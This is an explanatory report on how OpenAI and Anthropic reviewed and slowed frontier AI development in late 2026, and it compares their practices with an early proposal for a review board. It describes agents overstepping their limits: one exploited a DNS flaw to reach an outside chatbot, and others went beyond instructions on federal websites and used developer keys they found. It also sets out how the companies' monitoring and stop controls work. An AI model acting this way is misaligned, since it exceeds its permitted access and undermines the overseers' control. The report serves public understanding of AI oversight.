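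The main model involved was for internal research and OpenAI did not plan to release it, so a review just before release would never have covered it. The incident supports Yampolskiy and Fox's view that review has to begin at the research stage, although it was far from the catastrophe they feared. It also suggests that a safety test can be one of the more dangerous parts of a project, because testers deliberately try to bring out a model's harmful abilities.

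OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models to gather more evidence. It also announced that it would rewrite its framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original version, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that could hack on their own.

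The new monitoring uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In the race model, this precaution slows a team down, and a rival that skips it can spend the money on a larger model.

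### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent training on a search task found a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, they took much longer than it allowed.

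*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to collect education data that was in fact public. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future. It resumed on October 1, after adding two independent blocks against similar escapes.

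In November it described a fuller set of controls. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to a new stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. A central control room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their programs. The models also stop if the control room fails.

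Internal deployment greatly increases risk because the model can then access the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

The review before internal deployment is probably the most important addition, because companies used to concentrate on the release to customers. Legal requirements are still weaker for internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which links the company's practices to Californian and European law, covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that the models might get around human oversight.

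### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies had to slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. On November 30, he announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

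Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects in areas such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

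Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The delay probably affects the whole field much less, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' training continue in the meantime.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, the company will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei has proposed that companies generally wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps build the next, so that recursive self-improvement does not run out of control.

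Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it is still short because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

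A 14-day wait could still be useful if people learned something during it. That may be enough time to run tests and find an obvious fault, but it gives researchers little time to fix a deep one. The wait would do more good if Anthropic had to show that the model was safe before using it, rather than just wait.

### Comparison with the early review board

The table compares these arrangements with the board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2012.

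| | AI research review board | OpenAI in late 2026 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before a project starts | During training, before internal use and before release | Before the next pretraining run, and before a new model helps with AI research |
| Independence | Unclear, since the proposal did not name who would run it | The company decides, and a committee of its board oversees | The company decides |
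| Members | AI experts with training in the ethics of advanced AI | An advisory group of company leaders, top management and board members | Company leaders |
| Criterion | Whether the work might lead to AGI | What the model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards are adequate | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Power to stop work | Supervision, limits on funding, or a partial or complete ban | Can stop its own training or withhold a model | Can delay its own training or withhold a model |

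The companies' reviews are better than the early proposal in some respects. The reviewers can measure what an actual model does, while the early board would have had only a written plan. A company also controls its own computers, so it can stop a run in seconds.

The great weakness of these reviews is their lack of independence. IRBs also belong to the institutions whose research they review, but they have an outside member, and nobody at the institution can overrule a refusal. OpenAI's managers can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company's board committee is a stronger check because it can halt a release, and the two delays suggest that it sometimes uses its authority. But the public knows little about what the committee objected to.

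The criterion is also less strict than it looks. The company itself decides whether risk is "sufficiently" reduced and whether alignment meets a "higher standard", and it may lose customers if it delays. Yampolskiy and Fox's criterion was vague too, but their experts would have had less to gain from a favorable answer.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing independence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The program has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publishing results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared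 much more restrictive. Outside testers had already found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, which is a good reason to give such testers wide access.

Government evaluators are also advisers for now. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that dangers appear during development. It offered to help companies agree on better practices but does not want to impose requirements.

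### The critics and the companies' replies

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. This was a personal estimate, but it makes it hard to justify leaving review to the company alone, since few people would let the maker of any other product take such a risk on its own judgment.

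David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. CTech reported that OpenAI's ethics chief and head of systems safety had also left, and that staff described frustration and burnout. People leave for many reasons, so these departures are weaker evidence than Robinson's complaint, but they still matter because a company that reviews itself depends on experienced people who are willing to object.

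The pauses support OpenAI's reply to some extent, since it gave up training time twice within three months, but both followed incidents. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company will hold back before anything goes wrong, although one delay does not show that it would do so whenever its competitors were close behind.

Other critics thought slowing down was not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days.

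Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction, but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he thought the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

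Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely with the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. He has long argued that Anthropic should compete because it can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers.

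Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. The second point is fair with regard to recruitment, because a company does not need the best model to have the best safety practices. It is less clear that rivals would copy the practices of a company that was falling behind.

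Many employees agree that the companies cannot solve this problem separately. In July 2026, 1,386 staff at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on controlling the speed of automated AI research. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be difficult.

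Amodei has also proposed an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give evaluators access like that of employees, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The law would also restrain Anthropic's American rivals, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. It would not bind developers in China, so Lifland's negotiations would still be necessary.
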